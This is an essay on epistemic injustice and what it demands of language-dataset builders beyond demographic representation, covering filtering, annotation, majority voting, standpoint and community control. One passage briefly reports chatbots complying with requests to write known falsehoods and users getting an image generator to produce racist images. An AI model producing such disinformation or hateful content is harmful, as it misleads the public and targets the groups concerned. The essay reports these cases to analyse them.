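# Epistemic Justice in AI and Language Technology: What It Requires of Dataset Builders Beyond Demographic Representation

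## What epistemic injustice is and how a dataset can cause it

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. A jury that disbelieves a truthful witness because he is black does him this kind of wrong. A woman whose employer gropes her suffers it too if women have had so little say in making her society's vocabulary that it has no name for what he is doing. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the idea its current name and form in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. Writers such as Gayatri Spivak and Patricia Hill Collins had already developed much of the idea by describing how dominant groups silence colonised people and black women.

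Language datasets are collections of text or speech used to train and test AI systems such as chatbots, translation tools and filters for abusive posts. Most of this material began as one person telling another something. Whoever builds the dataset decides which of those people to include, which of their words to throw out as junk, what categories to sort the rest into, and whose interpretation to keep when readers disagree. These are decisions about credibility and concepts, the subjects of Fricker's theory. Builders who worry about fairness often look first at demographic representation, meaning the share of sources, subjects or annotators (the people who attach labels to data) that comes from each social group. Whether getting those shares right is enough depends on what exactly the injustice is.

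### Testimonial injustice

*Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of Fricker (2007), discusses the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in Alabama in 1935, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and that Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident. When the prosecutor asks why he did her chores for nothing, Robinson answers honestly that he felt sorry for her. The courtroom turns against him, because pitying a white person implies an advantage that the racial order denies a black man. The jury convicts. Fricker stresses that the jurors sincerely believe Robinson is guilty, because prejudice has shaped their judgement.

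In the central case, a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer gives her less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about her social identity. Fricker calls the injustice systematic when a person meets the same prejudice in work, school, courts and politics, and incidental when the prejudice is local. Her example of the incidental kind is a panel of journal referees who distrust a particular research method and so mark down everyone who uses it. The example shows that Fricker counts writing as a medium of testimony. This matters for data work because it means the author of a forum post can suffer testimonial injustice, just as a witness in a courtroom can.

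Fricker does not count a mistaken judgement of someone's credibility as testimonial injustice if nothing ethically bad went into it. Suppose a philosopher looks up an academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences, takes him for a doctor and gives little weight to his views on ethics. In fact he is an ethicist in a medical department. Fricker sees no testimonial injustice here, even if the web search was hopelessly careless.

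A person can also suffer this wrong without speaking. In a later paper, *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker discusses the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom a white gang stabbed at a London bus stop in 1993. His friend Duwayne Brooks, also black, was the chief witness. Officers at the scene barely questioned him, did not take him along to search the area although he knew where the attackers had last been, and read his distress as hostility. The police discounted some of what Brooks told them and never asked for much of the rest of what he knew. Fricker calls this failure to ask pre-emptive silencing.

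### Hermeneutical injustice

Carmita Wood worked in Cornell University's department of nuclear physics in the 1970s. A professor there made repeated sexual advances to her, and she eventually left the job. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not explain to the official why she had left, and her claim failed. Women who heard her story planned a public meeting about such treatment. They needed a name for the treatment to advertise the meeting, and settled on "sexual harassment".

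Fricker calls what happened to Wood at the benefit office hermeneutical injustice, a disadvantage in understanding or expressing one's experience because one's group was shut out of making the shared concepts. The professor also lacked the concept, but he did not need it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the parallel case of postnatal depression before medicine recognised it, when husbands, doctors and friends were suspicious of a woman's account of her own state. No individual hearer has to be prejudiced for this to happen, and the official who dealt with Wood may have been well disposed towards her.

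Critics soon pointed out that the phrase "the shared concepts" obscures the fact that a group may have good concepts of its own that outsiders do not use. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) calls this hermeneutical dissent. *Resisting Epistemic Injustices* (Schlüter, 2021) repeats an example from José Medina: gay people had ways of telling one another that they were being oppressed long before "homophobia" entered general use. Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) named the listeners' failing in such cases wilful hermeneutical ignorance, in which people in a dominant position go on misunderstanding an experience after those who live it have explained it. *A Cautionary Tale* (Dotson, 2012) builds on this and calls the resulting harm contributory injustice. Someone ignores a marginalised group's own concepts, insists on the dominant ones, and so prevents the group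 from contributing what it knows.

The distinction changes the remedy. Wood and her allies had to invent a concept, whereas someone facing contributory injustice already has one and needs other people to use it.

### Silence, labour and credit

Four more ideas bear on data work, and each picks out something that the definitions above would let through.

Dotson's earlier article, *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), describes how hearers' ignorance silences people. One way is testimonial smothering. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, define this as a speaker limiting her own testimony because she reasonably fears that the audience will misunderstand or misuse it. One of Dotson's examples is domestic violence in black American communities, where women may keep quiet because outsiders could take their accounts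 as confirming a stereotype of black men.

Nora Berenstain (2016) uses "epistemic exploitation" for cases where privileged people press marginalised people to educate them about oppression. The work is tiring and usually unpaid, and the people who asked for it often doubt the answers. Emmalon Davis (2018) describes "epistemic appropriation", in which ideas that a marginalised group developed pass into general use, the group loses the credit, and the ideas benefit people who were already better off.

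Christopher Hookway (2010) distinguishes being used as a source of information from taking part in working something out. A person can be allowed the first and denied the second. For example, a teacher might, out of prejudice, never take seriously the questions that one pupil raises in class discussion. The teacher isn't disbelieving her, because she hasn't asserted anything, and might even trust her on plain matters of fact. But she is still excluded from the inquiry. Someone whose posts are used in a training set, but whom nobody asked what the set should be for, is in roughly the same position.

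### Where the wrongs can enter a dataset

The builder first chooses websites, books, forums, broadcasts or recordings, or pays people to produce new material. Pre-emptive silencing can happen at this point simply because nobody asks a group to contribute. Smothering is harder to spot, because a corpus may contain the right proportion of posts by disabled people and still lack whatever they have learned not to post in public. Davis (2021), in *A Tale of Two Injustices*, observes that academic philosophy lacks diversity both in its practitioners' social identities and in their kinds of discourse. A corpus can lack either kind of diversity without lacking the other, and counting authors by social identity can reveal only a lack of the first.

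The builder then cleans the collection, often with a pretraining filter, which is a word list or classifier that removes text before a language model trains on the rest. A list that drops every page containing certain sexual words removes pornography, but also health advice that gay men wrote for one another. If those pages carried concepts found nowhere else in the corpus, the filter has the same effect as contributory injustice. A classifier that learned "quality" from edited prose does something closer to testimonial injustice, because it gives a writer less weight for spelling the way her neighbours speak.

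In labelling, annotators read items and choose from a label schema, which is a set of categories and their definitions. Annotators are hearers in the ordinary sense, and one who reads an unfamiliar dialect as aggressive makes the same mistake the police made with Brooks. The schema can also fail, whoever the annotator is. If the only choices are "abusive" and "not abusive", there is no accurate label for someone who quotes a slur to report it. This is a gap if the builder never thought of the case, but Pohlhaus's term, willful hermeneutical ignorance, fits better if annotators have complained about it for six months. A project that asks annotators from a targeted group to explain why a phrase hurts them, for the usual pay per item, comes close to what Berenstain calls epistemic exploitation.

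Aggregation turns several annotators' labels for one item into a single label or a distribution. Fricker argues that credibility, unlike wealth, does not have to be shared out, because there is no limited supply of it and a hearer can believe everyone who deserves belief. A majority vote limits the supply, because each item gets only one label and crediting three of five annotators means overruling the other two. If those two recognised something the other three had no way of recognising, that knowledge is lost from the data without anyone having considered it.

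Release covers the licence, the documentation and any route for corrections. Appropriation mostly happens at this stage, when a company releases a community's language under its own name. If the documentation does not record what the builder filtered out and which labels were disputed, later users will take the dataset for a neutral record, and the people missing from it will have no way to show that they are missing. An audit has to measure this kind of erasure.

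### The objection that a pipeline has no prejudices

Testimonial injustice by definition requires a prejudiced hearer. Matching text against a word list, multiplying numbers in a classifier and counting votes don't involve an opinion of anyone, so an engineer might reasonably say that a pipeline can produce bad data, even unfairly bad data, without committing testimonial injustice.

This is partly correct. If a typing error in a script discards every file containing the tone marks of written Yoruba, the loss is serious and the engineer was careless. But the error resembles the careless web search, and on Fricker's account it is not a testimonial injustice. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* does not extend the term to procedures as such, either. Fricker grants there that a rule can discriminate even if nobody who applies it is prejudiced, as when a minimum height for a job shuts out ethnic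 groups of lower average height. The paper classes this as indirect discrimination and does not pursue it.

Still, people write the word lists and other people do the labelling, and they can be prejudiced in Fricker's sense without holding prejudiced beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy relays the example of a feminist who sincerely believes in equality but responds badly to female political candidates, because an old image of women has outlasted the belief that went with it. In Fricker's account of the London police, an officer with no racist views of his own may, once in uniform, go along with a workplace culture of racial stereotypes in order to belong. A labelling team could likewise get into the habit of treating one group's posts as spam even if none of its members is a bigot.

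The objection also weakens over time. Fricker borrows Nomy Arpaly's example of Solomon, a boy from an isolated village who believes that women are poor abstract thinkers. His belief is an honest mistake while he has met no evidence against it, but it becomes prejudice if he keeps it after sitting in university classes beside women who are good at abstract thinking. Similarly, a team may be innocent when it ships the first version of a filter. But if someone shows the team whose writing the filter removes, and the team ships it again unchanged for no good reason, it can no longer defend itself by saying that software has no prejudices.

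The objection succeeds against a single piece of code considered alone, and it rightly discourages people from attributing every skewed output to prejudice. It does not apply to hermeneutical injustice, which does not require a prejudiced hearer. Some philosophers would concede even less to the objection. In *Domination, Epistemic Injustice and Republican Epistemology* (2012), James Bohman argues that identity prejudice does not adequately explain how epistemic injustice spreads and persists. He proposes a "republican" account instead, in which domination (one party's unchecked power over another) explains more. Dataset builders hold a good deal of unchecked power over the people in their data.

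### Better hearers or better institutions

The remedy Fricker proposed in 2007 was a virtue in the hearer, who knows that prejudice may be affecting her judgement, wants to correct for it, and succeeds reasonably often. If she cannot tell how much credibility a speaker deserves, she looks for more evidence or suspends judgement. For a company, this means training annotators in the dialects they will read, showing them the conversation around a post, and letting them answer "unsure" without penalty.

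The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), replies that this is important but insufficient. As Schlüter explains, she identifies three mechanisms that can do harm even when every individual behaves innocently. People judge credibility by markers such as degrees or "correct" pronunciation, and unequal schooling gives some groups fewer of these markers. People also favour the testimony of their own group. Finally, people who spend time together come to interpret the world in the same way (the "shared reality bias"), so outsiders' accounts stop making sense to them. When groups are segregated along lines of inequality, each of these habits becomes a source of injustice. Anderson's remedy is therefore integration, by which she means different groups associating as equals.

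Applied to datasets, Anderson's argument shifts attention from individual annotators to how the organisation is structured. Suppose engineers in one country write the label schema, contractors in another apply it, and the two groups never speak. The engineers share an outlook, so when a contractor reads a post differently, they will see her label as noise. If her pay depends on agreeing with the majority, she will learn to stop giving such labels. Changing the pay rule might fix this, but training in open-mindedness will not. On Anderson's account, the company should also ask what its filter treats as a sign of quality, and which people never had the chance to acquire that sign.

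Schlüter objects to this remedy, arguing that Anderson undervalues the spaces where oppressed groups have often worked out their best concepts, away from the people who oppress them. A company that scatters a few minority annotators through a large mixed pool would fail Anderson's condition of equal terms, and would also deprive those annotators of any chance to work out an interpretation together. In *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, John Christman (2012) argues that structural rules fail when the people who live under them see no point in them, and cites white resentment of affirmative action in the United States. An annotation rule that the annotators think is silly will probably fail too.

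Christman asks how anyone can tell an unheard injustice from special pleading when the concepts needed to describe it do not yet exist. The example is people who want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb that feels foreign to them, and who say that doctors refuse to listen. Christman takes no position on their claim and thinks only further discussion can settle it. A schema designer faces the same problem when a group asks for a new category. She cannot know in advance which requests will prove well founded, so she has reason to keep the schema open to revision and to record the requests she turns down.

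The two approaches are closer than the debate suggests. Anderson holds that structural remedies can "enable individual virtue to work", and Fricker has moved some way towards her. In an abstract in the programme for the University of Bristol conference *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker describes testimonial injustice as having expanded from dealings between individuals to include Anderson's structural kind. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* adds a political reason for concern with institutions, which is that freedom depends on being able to contest bad treatment, and people cannot do that if an institution will not hear them. A company's complaints procedure is therefore part of epistemic justice. If the staff who answer complaints about a dataset share the assumptions of the staff who built it, people who complain have little chance of being heard.

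### Four forms in generative AI

Most earlier work on algorithms and epistemic injustice dealt with systems that classify or decide, such as those that assign risk scores to prisoners. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends this work to systems that produce text and images, and distinguishes four forms of epistemic injustice, only some of which begin in the data.

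Amplified testimonial injustice occurs when a model repeats and spreads prejudiced accounts from its training data. The main evidence is a January 2023 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. GPT-3.5 complied with 80 of 100 requests to write up known falsehoods, including the claim that bereaved parents from the 2018 Parkland school shooting were hired actors. That March, GPT-4 complied with all 100. Kay and colleagues trace this form of injustice to biases acquired in training, and by definition it does start in the data. But the test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measured how readily the models complied with bad requests as much as what they had absorbed, and both models are long out of date. The paper's more durable point is that a model can deprive people of the credibility they deserve only if users trust the model too much.

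In manipulative testimonial injustice, a person deliberately uses the system to discredit others, as when users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for making racist images with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. The training data supplied the hate symbols, but the injustice began with the users, whose intentions a better dataset would not have changed.

Generative hermeneutical ignorance is a model's failure to grasp experiences outside the dominant culture. The example is a set of Midjourney images showing Native Americans, Japanese warriors and other people from the past in "group selfies", all with broad modern American smiles. Kay and colleagues attribute this to the limits of models that have no body and no cultural history. But the images come from one blogger's slideshow, which is too little evidence for that conclusion, and the training pictures may simply have included a great many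 smiling Americans. If so, much of this form of epistemic injustice begins in how images are sourced and captioned, which dataset builders can do something about.

The remaining form, hermeneutical access injustice, occurs when people get worse information because of who they are or what language they speak. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 in different languages how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For Turkish strikes on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, it gave lower numbers in Hebrew than in Arabic. The data seem the most likely source, since the texts in each language reflect their own side's view of whom to believe. Adding more Turkish text would presumably not close the gap, so changing how much text each language contributes is a poor remedy here.

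*A Cautionary Tale* warns that people who set out to identify epistemic oppression can perpetuate it. The warning applies to any list of forms of epistemic injustice, whether it has four entries or two. Dotson criticizes Fricker for presenting two forms as though they were the only ones, and offers contributory injustice as a counterexample. A team that audited a label schema in 2008 for prejudiced readers and missing concepts could have approved it even though it ignored concepts its annotators used every day. Kay and colleagues report a related criticism, that Fricker gave too little credit to the black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas earlier, but they keep the framework because it is useful. That seems defensible for dataset builders too, provided people outside the company can add new entries to the checklist.

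## Why demographic representation is not enough, and five requirements that follow

A builder who finds that a dataset contains few posts by women, or almost no text from Mozambique, will usually try to add more. This is often the right response, and representation does matter for epistemic justice.

### What representation achieves

The most obvious benefit of demographic representation is coverage, since a model cannot learn from words that nobody collected. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) describes the gap between a language's vitality among its speakers and its presence online as a direct source of hermeneutical injustice. People who live their whole lives in a language may find that language tools cannot handle what they say.

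Representation also helps builders discover whom a system fails. Imagine a filter for hateful posts in Portuguese, and a test set with 950 posts from Brazil and 50 from Mozambique. If the filter classifies 96% of the Brazilian posts correctly but only 60% of the Mozambican ones, its overall score is 94%, which looks fine. The builders will notice the problem only if they know which country each post came from. Even then, with only 50 Mozambican posts, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

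For this reason, a test set should not simply mirror the population, as Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) argue in *Representation in AI Evaluations*. They also use Portuguese hate speech as an example. A random sample of Portuguese text from the web would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, with few examples from places where the same words mean something else. "Bicha" is a queue in Portugal and a slur in Brazil. Suppose people in Portugal had ten times as many hateful expressions as Brazilians. A good test might then need ten times as many examples from Portugal, although far fewer people live there. Matching population proportions is therefore the wrong target even where representation is most useful.

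Comparing error rates across groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and collecting that information carries risks. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, accept that discrimination is hard to detect without it. They point to the early months of COVID-19 in the United States, when many state and local records left out race and so obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were. But collecting demographic data can expand surveillance and put people into categories that misdescribe them. It can also let the organisation that holds the data decide what counts as unfair treatment.

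The last benefit is legitimacy. Bergman and colleagues allow that some groups may have a right to have their experiences, views and welfare considered, whether or not this improves test results. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, similarly hold that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree. Legitimacy would therefore be a reason for representation even if demographic groups labeled data identically.

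### Twelve per cent of the annotators

Suppose 12% of a project's annotators belong to some group, exactly its share of the population. Each post goes to five annotators at random, and the majority label wins. Members of the group form the majority only if they supply at least three of the five labels. Adding the chances of three, four and five members gives

10 × 0.12³ × 0.88² + 5 × 0.12⁴ × 0.88 + 0.12⁵ ≈ 0.014,

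or about 1.4% of posts. If the builder doubles the group's share of the pool to 24%, the figure rises to about 9%. So a group with twice its proportionate share would still be outnumbered on more than nine posts in ten.

Asking for more labels per post has two opposite effects:

| Labels per post | 12% of pool: no member labels the post | 12% of pool: members are the majority | 24% of pool: no member labels the post | 24% of pool: members are the majority |
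|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 4.0% | 44% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 53% | 1.4% | 25% | 9.3% |
| 15 | 15% | 0.01% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

With fifteen labels per post, most posts get a label from at least one member of the smaller group, but the group almost never wins a vote. Extra labels help only if the builder does something other than count votes. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that estimates each subgroup's answers separately. In its simulations, the method needed more labels per item to recover the opinions of smaller groups.

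Five labels per post is high for the field. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that when projects send each item to only some of their annotators, most use two per item and some use as many as five. With two labels per post and a group that makes up 12% of annotators, 77% of the posts would get no label from the group. This calculation also assumes that all annotators label equally often. Fleisig and colleagues note that crowdsourcing projects often don't limit how much one person can label, so 12% of the annotators may supply far less than 12% of the labels.

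These figures describe who is in the majority, which matters most when a group's members agree with one another and disagree with everyone else. Real groups are much less uniform. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for a given text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

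Some evidence seems to support relying on demographics. *P1SCO* (2026) reports, from more than 28,000 annotations of social interactions, that gender, age, politics and nationality significantly predict people's labels, and that demographically similar annotators agree more than the whole pool does. But in a sample that large, even a slight influence can be statistically significant. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also finds that demographics matter more in judgements about social life than in tasks such as rating how similar two words are. It warns against predicting an individual's labels from her group.

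Wang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the findings by treating a person's judgement as the sum of a baseline for the text, a shift associated with her demographic profile, and a remainder specific to her. Averaging *n* people's judgements divides the variance of the remainder by *n* but leaves the shift they share unchanged. A group can therefore have a real tendency that is invisible in any one member's labels. In the example above, a post gets an average of 0.6 labels from the group, far too few to reveal what its members tend to think.

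Majority voting discards some of these tendencies. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models of how different demographic groups label content with a model of the majority's labels. Most groups had rules for spotting unsafe content that would flag items the majority had marked safe. The loss need not follow demographic lines. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), the majority label for whether a text expressed disgust agreed very poorly with the labels of 27 of the 82 annotators (Cohen's kappa below 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the 27 may have been careless, but a third of the pool is unlikely to have had nothing to contribute.

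A builder could avoid this loss by keeping every label. But even if the pool were perfectly proportionate, the annotators would still be choosing from categories somebody else wrote, for posts somebody else selected, and for a purpose nobody had discussed with them.

### Membership and standpoint

If demographic groups explain so little of the disagreement, recruiters may be looking for the wrong thing. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that recruiters often confuse membership of a group with a standpoint. A standpoint is insight gained by reflecting on a social position. Group membership makes that insight possible but does not guarantee it.

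The distinction comes from feminist philosophy. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, by Toole, breaks standpoint epistemology into three theses: what people know depends partly on their social situation, social disadvantage can bring an advantage in knowledge, and people have to achieve a standpoint. According to Fazelpour and Fleisher, people achieve a standpoint together, by examining and resisting the oppression that a group faces. In the process they develop concepts and habits of attention that other people lack. For example, a black woman with the relevant standpoint may notice that the compliment "strong black woman" can work as a harmful stereotype.

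If a project's few black annotators keep getting outvoted on racist posts, the builder may respond by hiring more. Fazelpour and Fleisher say this will not solve the problem if the new annotators have had no opportunity to develop the relevant expertise. The project will keep missing what it missed before, but its managers will now be confident that they have fixed the problem. This approach also treats every member of a group as an authority on the group's oppression, which is itself a stereotype.

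The achievement thesis also implies that outsiders can achieve a standpoint. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, points out that standpoint theorists do not hold that marginalised people automatically know more. She argues that these theorists must also accept that men can achieve feminist standpoints and that white people can achieve black feminist ones, because otherwise members of dominant groups would have an excuse for staying ignorant. An engineer who says that only disabled people can judge a disability dataset excuses herself from learning about it, though she may sound modest.

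To help builders recognise a standpoint, Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnerships with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, and suggest asking annotators to give reasons. In one of their examples, an evaluator sees a privacy risk in a system's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. In a vote, her warning would look like an outlier, but her colleagues could check her explanation. Judging annotators by whether their labels match those of activists would assume that the activists are right. The case for selecting annotators by standpoint is still philosophical, supported by research on how groups make decisions. Fazelpour and Fleisher do not report a direct test comparing annotators chosen for their standpoint with annotators chosen by demographic quota.

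### Diversity that fits and diversity that changes things

Recruiting people with the right expertise achieves little if nothing they say can alter the project. The anthropologist Anna Tsing distinguishes "scalable" diversity, which includes only what fits existing standards, from "meaningful" diversity, which changes them. A company that wrote a label schema in English, translated it into fifty languages and hired native speakers of each would gain diversity only in the scalable sense, because the schema would still have no labels for concepts that English lacks.

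One way to tell the two apart is to compare the project's documents from before and after the new people arrived. If the schema, guidelines and filter lists have not changed, the diversity was probably scalable. This is not proof, because the newcomers may have reviewed everything and approved it, so it also helps to know whether they could have changed anything and what happened to any changes they proposed. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) cites a related warning from the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann that adjusting the fields in a data form does not confront a hierarchy of power. Hoffmann adds that talk of inclusion can even defuse challenges to that hierarchy.

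### The Bengali audit

If representation among dataset makers were decisive, we would expect models trained on their datasets to reflect their backgrounds. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, tested this for Bengali, which more than 260 million people speak. They found 19 datasets for sentiment analysis, which classifies a text's tone as positive, negative or neutral. They used each dataset to train two existing language models, mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali, producing 38 models in total.

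The researchers fed these models sentences that differed only in signs of gender, religion or nationality. Both sentences in one pair said that water is an important element of the environment, but one used *pani*, the usual word for water among Bangladeshi Bengalis, and the other used *jol*, the usual word among Indian Bengalis. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), one model gave the *pani* sentence 0.98 and the *jol* sentence 0.11.

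Across the test sentences, 61% of the models gave significantly higher scores to male identities and 24% to female ones. The percentages were the same for Muslim and Hindu identities, respectively, while 50% of the models scored Bangladeshi identities higher and 26% scored Indian ones higher. Fewer models showed a bias when Das and colleagues compared only the final classification as positive or negative, with between 24% and 32% doing so on each dimension. With thousands of sentence pairs, a difference in scores can be statistically reliable even if it never changes a sentence's classification.

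They also asked the makers of the datasets about their backgrounds, and received answers for 12 of the 19. They found no significant relationship between those backgrounds and the direction of the models' biases. (The p-values were 0.77 for gender, 0.27 for religion and 1.0 for nationality, where a value below about 0.05 usually counts as significant.) This is weak evidence that makers' identities do not matter, because all 12 teams were Bangladeshi and none included a Hindu. The test therefore could not show whether Indian or Hindu makers produce different datasets.

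The results show that a shared background did not determine the outcome. Of the 24 models trained on these teams' datasets, 12 favoured Bangladeshi identities, five favoured Indian ones and seven showed no consistent preference. The underlying model also mattered. One dataset produced a consistent tilt towards Indian identities with mBERT and towards Bangladeshi identities with BanglaBERT. Builders therefore have to test a system to learn which way it leans, because they cannot infer this from who made it.

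Das and colleagues describe the lower scores as testimonial injustice by the models. That stretches the term, because a sentiment score measures tone, not the writer's credibility. The description would fit better if a forum used the scores to decide whose posts to hide.

The test sentences also illustrate Tsing's distinction. They came from the only benchmark of their kind in Bengali, which covers two genders, two religions and two nationalities. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out non-binary people, smaller religious minorities and Bengalis of other nationalities. Even with equal numbers of Hindu and Muslim sentences, the benchmark would have no category for Bengali Buddhists.

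### Who is in the room

Looking for standpoints creates its own problem, because the people easiest to find are often a group's most advantaged members. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò recalls a freelance journalist, Helen, who offered to give up a story and hand him her notes because she did not know what it was like to be black. Táíwò is black, but he is also a professor and the son of skilled immigrants from Nigeria, and he had not lived the life she wanted to write about either. Those advantages were also the reason he was on the phone with her.

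Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint epistemology but objects to deference. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, define deference as recognising that someone else is better placed to answer a question and then accepting her judgement as one's own. Táíwò argues that, as a general rule, deference leads to "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged people control its agenda and resources. Schools, prisons and immigration laws already determine who reaches positions of influence, and deferring to the people who get there does not change how they were selected.

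The objection applies readily to datasets. Advisory boards will tend to consist of people with degrees, good English and free time during the day. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of projects that involve outsiders in design, notes that some projects rely on experts or representatives who act only nominally on a community's behalf. The objection applies even to Fazelpour and Fleisher's advice to work with community leaders, since a leader may have a well-developed standpoint and still have interests of her own.

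But the objection does not justify going back to asking nobody. Táíwò says that deference is often an improvement on what came before it. He prefers what he calls a constructive approach, and gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where the drinking water contained lead. State officials insisted the water was safe and produced a doctored report to support their claim. Residents worked with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the report wrong. Deference from outsiders would not have given residents the clean water they needed or the means to establish the facts.

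A dataset builder could do something similar by giving a community the tools to investigate. If speakers of a dialect suspect that a filter deletes their writing, the builder can let them run their own texts through it and publish the results. The analogy is weaker for questions that a laboratory can't answer, such as whether a joke is demeaning. The builder will have to rely on people's judgement for those, but she can at least ask a wider range of people, including some who would never join a board, and make any representatives answerable to those they speak for.

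### Does every claim count as knowledge?

Epistemic justice can seem to require believing everyone. Suppose a team is building a dataset of health advice, and members of a community say that a local plant cures malaria. Labeling the claim false may seem to dismiss the community's knowledge, but someone may die if the team labels it true out of respect.

Malik and Neuweg (2025), in *Epistemic Decolonization*, argue that the demand to end the dominance of European ways of knowing can be self-defeating. This can happen, for example, if the demand rests on the idea that all perspectives have equal authority. The perspective of someone who sees nothing wrong with colonial contempt for local knowledge would then have equal authority too, and the complaint against that contempt would lose its force.

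This is a good argument against relativism, but epistemic justice does not require relativism. A hearer who avoids testimonial injustice gives each speaker the credibility she deserves, which may be very little. Mazzocchi (2022), in *Valuing Epistemic Heritage without Embracing Relativism*, argues that the mistake is to assume all systems of knowledge are equally valid without first examining what they contain. He draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who thought that reality allows many ways of knowing but resists some of them.

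The team owes the community a fair hearing. It should find out what people mean by "malaria", which may be a wider category of fevers, ask why they trust the plant, and assess the evidence without setting a higher standard because of who is speaking. This does not require the team to accept the claim as true, since the evidence may not support it. The dataset can record what people say in one field and what trials have found in another.

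A perspective can therefore get a fair hearing and still be rejected. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not every minority position merits preservation, and that giving equal space to both sides of a justified consensus would amplify outliers. Even Lockwood (2026), who proposes in *Equity Bias* to deliberately add more biases from more perspectives because no system can be neutral, wants AI systems to keep society's condemnation of human trafficking. Defending that choice requires judging some perspectives to be better than others.

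A consensus may look justified only because the people who reached it never heard the objections, so the team needs to record why it rejected a claim, in case the rejection was a mistake. Many labels are also not straightforward claims about the world. Whether a word insults the people it describes depends partly on how they take it, so their testimony is much of the evidence. If they say that a plant kills a parasite, their testimony is only a reason to investigate.

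### Five requirements

These arguments, and the wrongs that philosophers have identified, suggest five requirements for anyone who builds a language dataset. Different sources support different requirements, and the grouping is this reference's own. The closest match is a definition in *Advancing Data Equity* (2025), a study of practitioners, under which datasets should be representative, contextually accurate and co-produced in ways that reduce structural inequality. The definition does not mention who owns the dataset or how anyone could challenge it.

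The first requirement is fair credibility, which addresses testimonial injustice. Builders should weigh what people say by evidence of what they are likely to know about the subject, and should seek out people nobody has asked. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. They trace the confusion partly to the word "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but if she understands a post better than the others do, the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice. A project fails this requirement if it dismisses annotators merely for disagreeing, but it may dismiss those who click at random.

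People also need adequate concepts. The schema should leave room for concepts that nobody has named yet, to avoid hermeneutical injustice, and include concepts that a group already uses, to avoid contributory injustice. If annotators keep choosing "other" and writing the same comment beside it, the schema may be missing a concept of either kind.

The third requirement, a share in decisions, addresses the exclusion from inquiry that Hookway described. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists a closely related wrong, epistemic objectification: treating a person as a mere source of information, without a perspective or reasons of her own. Annotators are especially exposed to it, since their job is to supply labels. The remedy has to begin before the builder decides what the dataset is for. A company that claims to have met this requirement should be able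 to name a decision that changed because of what people said.

A community might help write a schema and then watch a company sell the dataset. The fourth requirement is therefore community control and benefit, which addresses epistemic exploitation and appropriation. Mitova (2025), in *Decolonial Epistemic Authority Reparations*, argues that colonisers' refusal to recognise colonised people as authorities was inseparable from material exploitation, and that acknowledgement cannot repair that refusal while ignoring the exploitation. Fleisig and colleagues raise a more everyday concern, that collecting minority opinions can burden a group without giving it a better service. Control also reduces the pressure towards testimonial smothering, because people who can stop others from misusing their words have less reason to hold back.

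Finally, builders should keep open records that people can contest. These should list what the filters removed, which labels annotators disputed, and which requests the team refused and why. Without these records, erasure is hard to prove. Lockwood demands that bias be both transparent and contestable, and publishing a document meets only the demand for transparency. To contest bias, people also need a way to reach someone with the authority to change the dataset.

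The requirements can conflict. A community that controls its texts may refuse to let anyone publish them, in which case the builder can publish a description of the collection instead. An audit of whose labels the team overruled needs demographic details that annotators may not want to give, so the builder can report totals for groups large enough that nobody could identify a member. The requirements also matter more for some datasets than for others. A list of common typing errors has little need for a community assembly, but a hate-speech dataset that will be used to decide whose posts to remove needs all five requirements.

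## Deciding with affected communities what to build

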